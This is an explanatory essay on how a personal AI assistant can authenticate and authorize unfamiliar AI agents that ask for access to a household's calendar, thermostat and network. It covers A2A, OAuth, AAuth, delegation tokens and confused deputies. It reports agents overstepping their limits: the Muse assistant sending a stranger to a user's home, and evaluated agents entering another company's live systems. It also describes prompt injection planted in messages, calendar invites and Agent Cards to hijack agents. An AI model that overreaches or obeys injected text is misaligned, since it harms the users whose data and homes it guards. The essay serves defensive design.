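# AI assistants as gatekeepers for other AI agents seeking access

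## When another agent asks an assistant for access

AI assistants now manage people's email, calendars and household devices, and they have begun to get access requests from AI agents run by other people or companies. These agents are programs that use a language model to plan a task and carry it out over many steps. An assistant may never have dealt with the agent before. It has to work out who sent the agent and what access, if any, it should have, often while the assistant's user is asleep or in a meeting.

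Suppose an agent contacts a user's assistant and claims to act for the user's electricity supplier. It says it wants to heat the house when power is cheap and leave the heating off when nobody is home. To do this, it asks to read a week of the user's calendar, control the thermostat and join the home network. The user has never mentioned such an agent to the assistant.

Reading the calendar would show the agent when the house is empty, which is why it wants access. It would also show everything else people put in calendars, such as the name of a clinic or the link to a private video call. Control of the thermostat would let the agent set the temperature at any hour. A bad setting could leave the house cold or freeze the pipes in January, though anyone who notices can turn the heating back up. Joining the home network is the biggest request, because a program on the network can try to reach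 everything else connected to it, including the cameras, the laptops and the router. It is also the hardest request to justify, since many smart thermostats are controlled through the manufacturer's servers and an outside agent could work them from there.

The supplier's agent is fictional, but assistants have already started to deal with one another. *Agent to Agent communication is coming. How will it work?* (Hylak, 2026) reproduces a post about a user of Instinct, a personal assistant that people reach by text message and phone, who had it ask their sister's Instinct for her Netflix code. Moltbook, a discussion site that admits only AI agents, brings together agents that belong to strangers, and 2.6 million agents registered in its first weeks, according to *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026). Companies are also deploying agents. *The Agentic Economy* (Rothschild,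 2026) calls these service agents and those of consumers assistant agents, and describes the adoption of both as already under way.

### What an assistant holds, and how a request reaches it

A language model by itself only produces text. An assistant is a language model plus software that turns some of its text into actions, such as sending an email or changing a setting. OpenClaw, the open-source program that Shapira and colleagues used for their experiments, connects a model of the user's choice to chat services, stored notes, a scheduler and a computer's command line. By default it also runs the model every 30 minutes to check whether anything needs attention, so the assistant can act without being asked. Muse, the assistant that Meta launched in September 2026, is meant for people who would never install OpenClaw. SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse*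 (2026) lists email, calendar, financial and smart-home apps among Muse's connections, which covers both the calendar and the thermostat in the example. An assistant would also need a connection to the router to let a newcomer onto the home network.

The model does not need the user's passwords for any of this. Usually the user signs in to the calendar service directly and approves the connection, and the service then issues an access token, a credential that lets its holder use the service within stated limits. For instance, an OpenClaw user can give the assistant a read-only token for Google Calendar, which lets it look up Thursday's appointments but not delete them. When a password is unavoidable, the software can hide it from the model. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes a secure store of credentials that Muse can use without seeing them.

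That is good protection against a leaked password, but much less so against another agent that persuades the assistant to use the password on its behalf. The supplier's agent doesn't need the calendar token if the assistant will open the calendar and read out the week's appointments.

Requests can come in through any channel the assistant watches. Instinct has its own phone number, email address and cloud computer, its founder said in an interview on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 (*个人Agent公司Instinct完成10亿美元C轮融资，估值100亿美元*, 2026). The agents in the *Agents of Chaos* experiments took messages by email and on Discord. Agents can also use the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), a set of rules for messages between agents that reached version 1.0 in March 2026. Under A2A, an agent can publish an Agent Card, a file describing itself and what it can do, at a standard web address. Another agent finds the card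 and sends a message that opens a task.

AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* points out that an A2A message has no field for the operation the sender wants, such as "read calendar", so the receiving agent has to infer it from free text. AGNTCY builds identity software for agents and so has an interest in such gaps, but anyone can check this claim against the published format. Whether a request comes by email or by A2A, the assistant's model has to read prose that somebody else wrote.

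This opens the way to prompt injection, in which text that a model reads as data is written to make it follow new instructions. For example, after the part about cheap electricity, the message from the supplier's agent might tell any assistant that reads it to send the user's contacts as well. A person would find this odd, but a language model takes in its user's instructions and the stranger's message as one stretch of text, and it can mistake the message for instructions from its user. Meta acknowledges in its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* that the model behind Muse, like many of its peers, is susceptible to such attacks when it works as an agent.

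### Who is asking, for whom, and for how much

Authentication means checking who is asking. In the example, that means checking that the agent comes from the electricity supplier and not from someone who typed the supplier's name into a message. Knowing that the caller is a machine doesn't settle this. Constantin (2026) reports in *Instinct raised $1B at $10B for an AI agent that rings restaurants* that, since 2 August 2026, EU rules have required systems like Instinct's, which phone businesses on a user's behalf, to say that they are not human. A restaurant that gets such a call knows it is talking to an AI but still has to take the AI's word for who sent it.

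Authorization means deciding what the one asking may do. People often confuse this with establishing who is asking, which is a serious mistake. If an agent proves that the supplier sent it, the assistant knows whom it is dealing with, but the supplier still has no particular right to see the user's medical appointments. Shapira and colleagues draw a related distinction between an agent's owner, who set it up and can change its permissions, and everyone else who can write to it. Some of the agents they tested carried out instructions from people who were not their owners.

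Delegation means giving another party some of one's own authority to act on one's behalf. In the example, the user has delegated the running of the calendar and the thermostat to the assistant, and the supplier, if the story is true, has delegated a job to its agent. A company can only delegate authority it has, so the supplier can send its agent to fetch the meter readings from its own database but cannot give it permission to read the user's calendar. That permission has to come from the user, or from the assistant if the user has left such decisions to it.

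A permission also has a scope, the data and actions it covers, which is harder to write than it looks. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house* (Sataua, 2026) describes a case from late September 2026, when Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, let Muse handle the sale of a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Muse agreed on a price and gave the buyer Robb's home address. When the buyer arrived, Muse sent "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account. Robb was out and knew nothing about it, and the buyer left after about 20 minutes. The buyer was human, but an agent could have asked for the address just as easily.

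When the story came out, Sood (2026) wrote in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that it was unclear whether Muse had broken its limits. Three weeks later, EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) traced the visit to a standing setting that let Muse answer Marketplace messages. Robb had expected Muse to ask again before anyone came round. By that account, Muse was allowed to reply to messages, and a reply can contain anything, including an address.

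Hylak gives a smaller example of the same difficulty. A roommate's agent should be able to ask Hylak's assistant whether Hylak has bought dish soap lately. The assistant has to look through past orders to answer, and those orders would also reveal the most embarrassing thing Hylak ever bought. A permission worded as "may ask about orders" would let the agent ask about either. Hylak concludes that assistants will need something like social skills. That may be true, but a simpler remedy for the dish soap question is for the assistant to look at the orders itself and answer yes or no.

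Security engineers would call that an application of least privilege, the rule that each party gets only the access its task requires. To learn when the house is empty, the supplier's agent needs only a list of hours, not the calendar. It may not need even the list. The assistant already has access to the calendar and the thermostat, so if the supplier's agent sent it the week's electricity prices, the assistant could plan the heating itself without sharing anything. The supplier might reply that it wants direct control to cut demand at short notice, which would be an argument for letting its agent adjust the thermostat within a range. In neither case would the agent need access to the home network.

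### The possible answers and the two ways to be wrong

Besides granting or refusing access, the assistant can limit it or attach conditions. Personal Agent Protocol proposes a standard for the opposite situation, in which a person's agent approaches a company. Under it, a hotel might let any agent search for rooms, show reservations only after the user has signed in, and take a booking only with the user's approval. Personal Agent Protocol criticizes companies today for either blocking an agent or letting it sign in as the customer and do anything the customer could.

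When the supplier's agent asks for access, the assistant can grant the whole request or only part of it, such as the list of empty hours and a thermostat range of 16 to 21 degrees. It can also ask the user and wait for an answer before acting. A2A supports this by letting an agent pause a task and mark it as waiting for authorization, but the protocol doesn't specify what the resulting permission covers, how long it lasts or how anyone revokes it. The assistant can also refuse, which protects the household. If it then tells the user, or the real supplier through its published contact details, that someone is impersonating the supplier, it might protect the supplier's other customers too.

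Granting less access than an agent requests is often sensible, but the assistant still needs to know who is asking, because even limited information can be harmful. For example, a burglar would want a list of the hours when a house will be empty.

An assistant can err by admitting a harmful agent or by turning away a useful one. Whether the harm from admitting an agent can be undone depends on what the agent can access. The user can reset a thermostat, but can't undo access to a calendar, because once an agent has read something there is "no taking back" the data, as Ebrahim Bagheri, who teaches information science at the University of Toronto, told Sataua. Network access is probably the worst, since the damage may have reached another device by the time the user withdraws permission. So the same doubt about the supplier's agent could justify granting access to the thermostat and refusing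 the rest.

Wrongly granting access is also more likely to be noticed than wrongly refusing it. If a stranger turns up at a user's door, it gets into the news. A user whose assistant turned away the real supplier pays a bit more for heating and most likely never learns why. Anyone who judges assistants only by their incidents will therefore conclude that the best one refuses everything. But blanket refusal can lead to workarounds. Personal Agent Protocol describes companies working to detect agents while the agents work to avoid detection. A user who badly wants the cheap heating can also bypass the assistant by giving the supplier's agent a password, which is worse than nearly any limited permission the assistant could have granted.

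### Four kinds of requester

The opening message could be word for word the same from four quite different senders.

An agent may really come from the supplier and have only the purpose it states, yet still ask for more access than it needs. Its programmer may have found it easier to request a whole calendar than to work out which hours were relevant. An agent's honesty is therefore no reason to grant its request in full.

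An impersonating agent uses the supplier's name but belongs to someone else. Authentication is meant to catch this kind of agent, and a sound check is enough to do so.

A hijacked agent is harder to detect because it passes that check. It is the supplier's agent and its credentials are valid, but somebody has redirected it through prompt injection. Many calendars display invitations from strangers, so an attacker could send the user an invitation with instructions in the description for the supplier's agent to read. An agent that behaved well on Monday might be collecting addresses by Wednesday without the supplier knowing. An assistant that checks identity only at the start would miss the change.

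An agent can overreach without an attacker's involvement. The supplier sent it and the user approved it, but it goes beyond what they had in mind because doing so helps with the job. An agent told to reduce consumption in the evening peak might find the car charger on the home network and switch that off too. According to AGNTCY, agents in a 2026 OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation went into another company's live systems looking for anything that would help them complete a legitimate test. AGNTCY blames permissions that are attached to an agent instead of a task. If the user has given the supplier's agent permission to use the home network, that permission covers switching off the charger, and the user finds out in the morning, when the car doesn't have enough charge to get to work. Permission to adjust the thermostat for one week would not have covered the charger.

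## How an unfamiliar agent proves who it is

Any agent can claim to represent an electricity company, so the assistant has to ask for proof that an impostor couldn't send. In practice, the agent shows that it controls a particular domain name or holds a particular secret key.

Keys for this purpose come in pairs. The owner keeps the private key and publishes the public one. Software uses the private key to compute a signature, a string of characters that matches one exact message, and anyone with the public key can check the match. If somebody changes a single letter of the message, the check fails. The mathematics is old and reliable, but finding out which public key belongs to the supplier is hard.

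### A first contact under A2A

A2A is the obvious protocol to start with because the Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts it, counts more than 150 organizations among its supporters. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* (A2A Protocol Working Group, 2026) defines the agent that opens a conversation as the client and the agent that receives it as the server. Here, the supplier's agent is the client and the assistant is the server. Only servers have to publish an Agent Card, so the first card anyone reads in this exchange is the assistant's, and the supplier's agent doesn't need to have one.

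The supplier's agent fetches the assistant's card from a fixed location on the assistant's domain and looks up which security schemes the assistant accepts. A2A allows five:

- an API key, which is a fixed password for programs
- a password or token sent by ordinary HTTP authentication
- OAuth 2.0, the standard that lets one service use an account at another without learning the password
- OpenID Connect, which adds sign-in to OAuth
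- mutual TLS, in which both ends of an encrypted connection prove that they hold a key

The supplier's agent then obtains a credential of the right type and sends it with every request. It usually goes in the HTTP headers, separate from the message text, so ordinary software can check it before the model reads the message.

| Step | Who takes it | Status in A2A 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish an Agent Card | Assistant | Required |
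| List security schemes in the card | Assistant | Optional |
| Sign the card | Assistant | Optional |
| Check the card's signature | Supplier's agent | Recommended |
| Encrypt the connection | Both | Required in production |
| Check the assistant's TLS certificate | Supplier's agent | Recommended |
| Authenticate every request | Assistant | Required |
| Check what the caller may do, on every request | Assistant | Required |

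A2A requires the assistant to authenticate the caller, but it leaves the two parties to arrange, outside the protocol, how the caller gets its credential. That works between companies with a contract, where one IT department can issue a key to the other. An agent that has no prior arrangement with the assistant has no such credential, and A2A provides no way to get one. The problem is worse if the assistant's card lists no security schemes, because the assistant then has no declared requirement to enforce.

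If the supplier publishes a card for its own agent, the assistant can read that too. To check the card's signature, the assistant's software removes the signature and rewrites the rest in a standard form, with the fields in a fixed order and no spare spaces, so that both sides work from identical text. It then fetches the public key and tests the signature against that text. If the test succeeds, nobody has altered the card since the holder of the key signed it. According to the documentation for AG2, an open-source framework for building agents, encryption alone can't guarantee this because it protects only the connection, whereas a signature still works after a directory has stored the card and passed it on. Somebody who could swap an unsigned card could send callers to a different address.

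The A2A specification also presents the signature as evidence that a card comes from the provider it names. This holds only if the reader already knows the provider's key. The signature can include a web address for the public key, but the signer chooses that address. An impostor can put the provider's name on a card, sign it with a new key and link to the matching public key, and the signature will still pass the check. Ghumare (2026) likewise explains in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, that a signature shows whether the card is intact, but the card's reader must still decide whether to trust the organization behind the key. The assistant can reduce this risk by accepting only keys it finds on the provider's own domain.

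Even a genuine card is little evidence of who is calling, because anyone can link to the supplier's card. The assistant can treat the request the way banks tell customers to treat a suspicious phone call, which is to hang up and ring the number on their bank card. It would contact the agent at the address in the supplier's card, over a connection whose certificate belongs to the supplier's domain, and ask whether that agent had sent a request. A2A has no standard query for this, so the supplier would need to support one.

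### Recognizing an agent that never registered

OAuth has traditionally avoided dealing with unfamiliar programs by having developers register each program in advance with every service it will use. The service then issues the program an identifier. Hardt (2026), in *AAuth Protocol*, points out that an identifier from Google is meaningless at GitHub. A supplier with a million customers can't register by hand with each customer's assistant.

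The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data, offers an automatic alternative: a program sends a registration request and receives an identifier. This saves labour but doesn't prove the program's identity, because it can register under any name. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), from the July 2026 revision, keeps automatic registration only for compatibility with older servers and recommends using web addresses as identifiers instead.

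*OAuth Client ID Metadata Document* (Parecki and Smith, 2026), a draft adopted by a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body behind most internet standards, defines a way for an agent to use a web address as its identifier. Suppose a supplier's agent wants access to a calendar that an assistant offers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The agent gives an address on the supplier's domain as its identifier. The authorization server, which issues access tokens for the calendar, downloads a file from that address. The file names the agent and lists the addresses where the server may send the result after the user approves the request.

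The return addresses stop a simple impostor. A fraudster can quote the supplier's identifier, but the server will send the approval code to the supplier, where the fraudster can't collect it. The file can also contain the agent's public keys. The agent can then sign its request for a token, and the server can check the signature without having shared a secret with the agent.

Both this method and card checking require the assistant's software to fetch an address that a stranger supplied. If the assistant runs on a device at home, the stranger could supply the address of the user's router, and the request would then come from inside the network. Under A2A, agents are supposed to reject such private addresses when a client gives them an address for notifications, and the same precaution makes sense for any address offered as proof of identity.

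Hardt's AAuth draft goes further than MCP by giving every running agent its own key. AAuth identifiers have the form aauth:name@domain, where the domain belongs to an agent provider, the server that issues the agent's identity. In the example, the supplier would be the provider. Its agent generates a pair of keys and proves itself to the supplier, which then issues an agent token, a signed statement that the agent's name goes with its public key. The draft recommends that the token last no more than 24 hours.

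The agent attaches this token to each request and signs the request with its private key. The assistant fetches the supplier's public keys from a fixed place on the supplier's domain and uses them to check the token. It then checks that the key in the token matches the signature on the request, and that the agent signed the request within the last 60 seconds. The two sides don't need to arrange anything beforehand, and one set of keys covers all of the supplier's agents.

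AGNTCY's identity software offers another form of proof, the agent badge, a credential in which an issuer signs a description of an agent, such as its A2A card. The assistant looks up the issuer's public key and uses it to check the signature. A badge issued by the agent's own supplier adds little to a signed card. A badge is more useful when it comes from an issuer the assistant already has reason to trust, such as an industry body that has checked the supplier. Because anyone can copy a badge, the agent still has to show that the badge belongs to it, for example by signing the request with a key named in the badge.

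MCP already recommends web-address identifiers, but it makes authorization optional, so a developer can follow the standard without checking any agents. AAuth remains one person's proposal, which the IETF has not adopted, and it was still changing when draft 11 came out in September 2026.

### Why a key is better than a token

Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which means anyone who holds one can use it. A Model Context Protocol (MCP) client sends one with every request. MCP requires servers to reject tokens issued for a different server, so a stolen calendar token won't work on the thermostat, but it will still work on the calendar.

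Bearer tokens leak because programs have to keep sending them, and they end up in log files and error reports. A newer risk with AI agents is that the token ends up in text the model can read, and a prompt injection then causes the model to repeat it to somebody else.

A private key never has to leave the machine that made it. Someone who copies an AAuth request gets the agent token and one signature, but neither is enough to sign another request. The signature covers the time and the destination, and the request also carries a fingerprint of its contents, so a thief can't turn Monday's question about electricity prices into a request for the calendar on Tuesday.

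The thief can still resend the same request within the 60 seconds. Hardt's draft allows servers to remember recent signatures and reject repeats, but doesn't require it. A repeat hardly matters for the thermostat, since setting it to 19 degrees twice has the same effect as setting it once, but it matters a lot for the calendar, because the thief would receive the same week of appointments that the supplier did. An assistant that guards anything private should therefore keep a list of recent signatures and reject repeats.

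Mutual TLS, one of A2A's five schemes, makes the caller prove that it holds a key, as AAuth does, and OAuth has an extension called DPoP that ties an access token to a key. Both take more work to set up than a bearer token, which is probably the main reason bearer tokens remain the usual choice.

An agent's private key can also leak, for example if an intruder copies it from the supplier's servers. The intruder could then sign requests that appear valid. Short token lifetimes limit the damage, because the supplier can refuse to issue that agent another token, but the assistant may not learn of the theft. Under AAuth, the supplier reports a withdrawn agent token only to the agent's person server, a service that represents whoever the agent works for. An assistant that relies on the agent's identity alone would keep accepting the stolen key until the token expired, which could take a day.

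Theft of the supplier's own signing key would be worse. The thief could then create any number of agents in the supplier's name and use them to collect a list of empty houses. AAuth lets assistants keep a copy of the supplier's public keys for up to 24 hours, so they could go on accepting the stolen key for that long after the supplier replaced it.

### What a valid signature does not prove

If the request arrives with an AAuth signature and every check succeeds, the checks establish that whoever controls the domain vouched for this key and that someone with the key signed the request in the last minute, but they don't establish that the domain belongs to the supplier.

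A fraudster can register a domain that differs from the supplier's by a hyphen or one letter. Certificate authorities, which issue TLS certificates, will give one to anyone who controls the domain, often automatically and for free. The fraudster can then publish an Agent Card with the supplier's name and logo, since the card has fields for both and nobody checks them. Every signature will be valid, but the signatures prove only that the fraudster controls the lookalike domain.

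Software can tell the two domains apart by comparing them character by character, but it needs the correct one to compare against. The assistant often already has a reliable source for it, such as a contract or the saved login the user pays the electricity bill with. The agent's own message and an email that looks like a bill are not reliable, since a fraudster could have sent either.

An honest agent will sometimes fail this test because many companies hire contractors. The heating agent might run on the domain of a software firm the user has never heard of. That firm can prove its own identity, but it also has to prove that the supplier hired it, which is a question of delegation.

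The agent's description of its abilities is another weak point. An Agent Card lists skills as names, descriptions, tags and examples, and Ghumare notes that the protocol gives them no agreed meaning. The supplier's agent might claim that it is an expert in heating old houses and that it deletes all calendar data after a day. If the supplier signed the card, the signature shows that the supplier published those claims, so the user has grounds to complain if they are false, but it isn't evidence that they are true.

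An agent's card, which describes the agent, can also be used in an attack. Ghumare reports two such attacks that the security company Palo Alto Networks has described. In one, an attacker copies a trusted card and changes only the address to which callers send their work. Checking the signature against the right key stops this. In the other, the attacker hides instructions in the card's descriptions or examples, hoping that a model will follow them. A signature doesn't prevent this if the attacker signed the card. An assistant that fetches an unfamiliar agent's card to identify it may therefore let in a prompt injection. It is safer for ordinary software to check the card and pass the model only the result, such as the verified domain.

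A hijacked agent also passes all of these checks, because it still holds its key. Giving each running agent its own key helps mainly after a hijacking, because the supplier can identify the hijacked agent and cut it off without stopping the others.

### Reputation scores and cheap identities

If an assistant can predict so little about an agent's behaviour from its identity, it could check how the agent has behaved elsewhere, as people do with restaurants and online sellers. Agents could rate one another after each job, and a registry could publish the scores. The assistant could then see that 10,000 others had dealt with the supplier's agent and were satisfied.

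But all 10,000 might be the same person. Microsoft researcher John Douceur analysed this problem in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), named after a book about a woman with multiple personalities. He considered a network where nobody is in charge of identities and a computer knows others only through the messages they send. That computer can't tell whether two names belong to two machines or one.

The gatekeeper could require each name to complete a task that uses up resources, such as a long calculation, on the theory that one machine can't do the work of many. But the task has to be easy enough for the weakest honest participant. An attacker with ρ times that participant's resources can complete it for ρ names, rounded down to a whole number, so an attacker with a thousand times the computing power can pass as a thousand participants.

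Even that limit holds only if the computer tests all the names at once. If it tests them one after another, the attacker can reuse the same machines for each name and create as many names as they want. Personal recommendations don't solve this either. If the computer accepts any newcomer that *q* accepted names vouch for, an attacker who has got *q* names accepted can vouch for an unlimited number of others. Douceur concluded that without a central authority to vouch for identities, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions about how equal and well coordinated the participants are.

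AI agents make the attack cheaper. Anyone with a domain can act as an AAuth provider and create new identifiers for free by changing the part before the @ sign. A registry could count each domain once, however many agents it has, so that each false identity would cost roughly ten dollars a year. Five hundred fake satisfied customers would then cost about $5,000 a year, which a fraudster targeting thousands of households could easily afford. A large number of new names wouldn't look odd either, given how quickly agents signed up to Moltbook.

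When identities are easy to create, an agent can also escape a bad score by coming back under a new name. The registry can discourage this by ranking newcomers no higher than agents with poor records, but that penalizes honest newcomers, such as the supplier's first agent. It doesn't stop a fraudster from doing small jobs well for months and then using the good score once for something large. A score earned with one type of access is also weak evidence about another. If a thousand households let an agent adjust their heating without complaint, that is decent evidence that it handles heating well, but almost no evidence of how it would handle calendars.

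The assistant's own records are more dependable than strangers' opinions, because no outsider can add to them. A stable identifier helps the assistant match an agent to its record, even if the identifier reveals nothing about the person or company behind the agent. An AAuth identifier survives a change of keys, so the assistant can tell that the agent asking in March is the one that behaved well in January. These records don't help at a first contact, but with them the assistant doesn't have to rely on strangers' opinions for long.

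### Registries and certification

Douceur's argument allows for a central authority, such as a registry that checks its entries. A2A has no standard registry yet, which Ghumare lists among the protocol's gaps. The specification mentions curated catalogues of agents, but developers have to choose or build their own. A catalogue that checked each entry would help against both lookalike domains and large numbers of fake identities, because a fraudster would have to pass the check for every new name.

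How much a registry of agents would help depends on what it checks. Web certificates are a precedent. Certificate authorities sell a more expensive type of certificate for which they verify a company's legal identity, and browsers used to display the company's name from it beside the web address. In 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll registered a company called Stripe, Inc in Kentucky and obtained a certificate in that name. The authority had correctly verified that the company existed, but browsers then showed Carroll's site under the same name as the well-known payments company Stripe, which is incorporated in Delaware. In 2019 Chrome and Firefox stopped showing company names in the address bar.

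An electricity supplier is easier to verify than most companies, because in many countries it needs a licence to operate. A regulator could publish the domain of each licensed supplier, and assistants could check an agent's domain against the list. A second Stripe, Inc would not get onto the list without a licence to sell electricity. The assistant would still have to find out which licensed supplier serves this household, which it can do from the saved login for paying the bill.

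Certifying how an agent behaves is much harder than certifying who runs it. A tester can try the supplier's agent on a hundred simulated households and report that it never asked for more than it needed, but if the supplier replaces the underlying model the following week, the certificate no longer describes the agent in use. Even if the supplier changes nothing, a test on friendly households is weak evidence of how the agent will behave when it reads a malicious invitation. A certificate of behaviour would have to specify the exact version tested and expire when that version changes, and the assistant would need a way to confirm which version it was talking to. An AAuth agent token can include extra statements about an agent's software, but Hardt leaves their content to later specifications.

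For now, an assistant can learn more from certification about who is accountable for an agent than about what the agent will do. This has some practical value, because a licensed supplier whose agent leaks a list of empty houses answers to a regulator and can lose customers, while someone who rented a lookalike domain for ten dollars can let it lapse.

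## Whose authority the requesting agent carries

Suppose the agent belongs to a software firm that plans heating for the supplier, and the assistant has verified the firm's domain and the agent's key. The agent still has no right to see the calendar unless someone with authority over the calendar has given permission.

An agent can act on its own authority, its company's or owner's, or that of the assistant's user. A message that begins "I'm contacting you about the heating plan" doesn't show which, and the assistant needs different evidence for each.

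### What each claim needs as evidence

An agent that acts for itself only has to prove its identity. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft on applying existing standards to agents, has such an agent use its own credentials to get a token. No user takes part, so the token carries no user's authority. The assistant can give this agent whatever access, if any, it would give a stranger.

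An agent that acts for its company has to prove that the company sent it. The heating firm could show a statement, signed with the supplier's key, that names the firm's agent, describes the job and gives an end date. A signed Agent Card can't replace this statement, because it describes an agent but doesn't assign it a job. The statement shows only that the supplier approves the request. Likewise, if a sister's assistant asks for the user's Netflix code, proof that the sister sent the assistant shows only that she wants the code.

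An agent that claims to act for the assistant's user needs evidence from that user. Kasselman and colleagues recommend getting it through OAuth's usual sign-in and approval. Once the user has approved the request, the agent proves its own identity to the authorization server and exchanges a one-time code for an access token that identifies both the agent and the user.

The supplier might offer weaker evidence, such as a record that the user tapped "yes" in its app. Kasselman and colleagues accept on-screen confirmation only if it leads to a permission from the authorization server. This seems right, since the supplier controls the app and could produce the record without the user. The assistant can also search its own records. If the user never mentioned the agent, that counts against the claim, but only slightly, because people sign up for tariffs and forget what they agreed to.

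### Reading a delegation token

The heating firm's agent has a more complicated claim. It says that the user gave the supplier a permission and that the supplier passed part of it on. A token can record both steps. AGNTCY has published a sample token for an agent that restarts a payment service, though it doesn't issue such tokens yet. Adapted to the heating example, with plain words in place of codes, it would look like this:

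```json
{
  "iss": "the user's authorization server",
  "sub": "the user",
  "aud": "the user's assistant",
  "exp": "end of 17 January 2027",
  "cnf": "fingerprint of the heating agent's key",
  "act": {
    "sub": "the heating firm's agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "the supplier's agent"
    }
  },
  "authorization_details": [
    {
      "type": "calendar_summary",
      "actions": ["read"],
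      "datatypes": ["hours when the house is empty"],
      "period": "11 to 17 January 2027"
    }
  ]
}
```

The issuer (`iss`) is the server that signed the token, and the audience (`aud`) is the only party that should accept it. The subject (`sub`) is the person whose authority the agent is using. If `sub` named the agent instead, that would mean the agent was acting for itself, as an IETF draft on transaction tokens for agents specifies. The actor (`act`) is the agent now using the person's authority, and the actor nested inside it is the one that handed the authority over. The `cnf` field ties the token to the heating agent's key. The last block contains the permission, which covers empty hours for one week but not the thermostat or the home network.

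The heating agent gets this token through token exchange. The supplier's agent already holds a token with the user as subject and itself as actor. It sends that token to the authorization server along with a credential for the heating agent. The server checks both and issues a new token with the heating agent as the current actor. The server can also leave the actor out, which IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* calls impersonation. The calendar's log would then show the user reading their own calendar. An assistant that deals with strangers' agents should require tokens that name the actor.

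It shouldn't rely on the nested history, however. Under the IETF standard, only the current actor and the token's top-level fields count in an access decision, and earlier actors are "informational only". The supplier's name in the inner field is therefore no reason to grant more access. *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, an unsigned note from February 2026, describes how a compromised agent that takes part in several chains can get an honest server to sign a token recording a handover that never happened. This is possible because the standard doesn't make the server check that the two credentials belong together.

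The note makes a fair point that companies will use the history in audits even if it is only informational. If the user later asks who read the calendar, a false history could lead them to blame the wrong firm. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes six ways to record the path, and *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to identify actors across different kinds of token. Both are drafts, so an assistant can't count on strangers following either.

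An agent may also delegate all or part of its authority, but never more. If the user lets the supplier's agent see the empty hours and set the thermostat between 16 and 21 degrees, that agent can give the heating agent access to the hours alone. The heating agent can't then give a weather service access to the appointments, because it received only the hours. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds that an agent can't activate a permission early. If the user wants to approve the heating plan before anyone touches the thermostat, finishing the plan doesn't count as approval, even if all the agents agree that it is ready. A token can express a smaller permission, but the server has to compare it with the previous permission. AGNTCY lists narrowing permissions at every step among the features that still need a standard.

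Inside a single organization, an assistant may have one component that receives requests, another that queries the calendar and a third that writes replies. Instead of passing the original access token around, these components can exchange it for a transaction token. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) describes this token, which is designed to carry the identities of the user and the software through every internal step. The token is valid for only one request with fixed details, so a thief can't use it to ask for a different week. It works only where all the components trust the same issuer. *Txn-Token Chaining Profile* (Fletcher, 2026) covers the harder case of a request that crosses into another company, as it does between the supplier and the heating firm.

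### The confused deputy

A token protects the calendar only if something checks for it, and the heating agent could, without presenting one, ask the assistant to read the calendar out. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that is tricked into using its own access on behalf of a requester that lacks it.

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can execute, and could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language and stored them in a directory called SYSX, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to files there. SYSX also held the company's billing records. A customer learned the name of the billing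 file and named it as the file for debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write to SYSX, the operating system let it overwrite the file, and Tymshare lost the billing information.

The obvious repairs don't work well. Rejecting files outside the customer's own directory would block customers who had good reasons to send output elsewhere. Rejecting anything in SYSX might block people with legitimate access to files there, and the name SYSX didn't exist when the programmers wrote the code. If the compiler rejected the billing file by name, somebody would have to update it for every new sensitive file. Hardy points out that the code was correct at first and became wrong when Tymshare gave the compiler its extra permission.

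Hardy wrote that the compiler "serves two masters". It had the customer's authority for writing debugging output and its own for writing statistics, but had no way to indicate to the operating system which one applied. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two. This fixed the problem with the billing file, but some programs soon needed more than two kinds of authority, and permissions for things other than files needed separate fixes.

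Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that identify a file and also let the holder use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler would use only that capability to write there. A customer without access to the billing file would have no capability for it to give the compiler. Hardy worked for Key Logic, which had built an operating system on this principle, so he wasn't neutral, but the argument doesn't depend on the product.

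The user's assistant is in the compiler's position. If it uses its own token to look up Thursday for the heating agent, the calendar service receives a valid request from the user's assistant and returns the clinic appointment. Under Hardy's solution, the heating agent would supply its own token, and the assistant's software would use only that token for the agent's lookups. A request for appointments would then fail, provided the calendar service can enforce a permission as narrow as "empty hours".

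Unlike the compiler, a language model may have read the whole calendar for the user that morning, and it can repeat what it read without looking anything up. The token can't prevent that, so the assistant would need to answer strangers from a separate session that starts without the user's data.

### Models that didn't ask on whose behalf

Models can become confused deputies without anybody trying to trick them. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, built a simulated company in which an employee asks an assistant a harmless planning question. The assistant can search only a public directory, so it passes the question to a specialist agent in HR, finance or security that can read the full record. The employee is allowed to see only some of that record. Ma and colleagues ran ten models three times in each department, 90 runs in total.

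Restricted information reached the employee in 70 of the 90 runs (78%). In one run, an employee named Alex asked about a project's budget and also received a vendor's sealed bid of $2,437,910. The specialists disclosed something restricted in 73 runs, and the assistants passed it on in all but three of those. In 30 HR runs, the models never revealed anyone's pay, but they revealed performance ratings in 21. They seem to have judged what was sensitive without finding out what the employee was allowed to see.

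The specialist could have checked the requester's authority by using a tool to send a question back to the agent that had delegated the task, since the reply included the employee's verified identity and permissions. Models used this tool in six runs, always after reading the record, to ask about things like which fiscal year applied. In all 90 runs, no model asked who the requester was or what that person could see.

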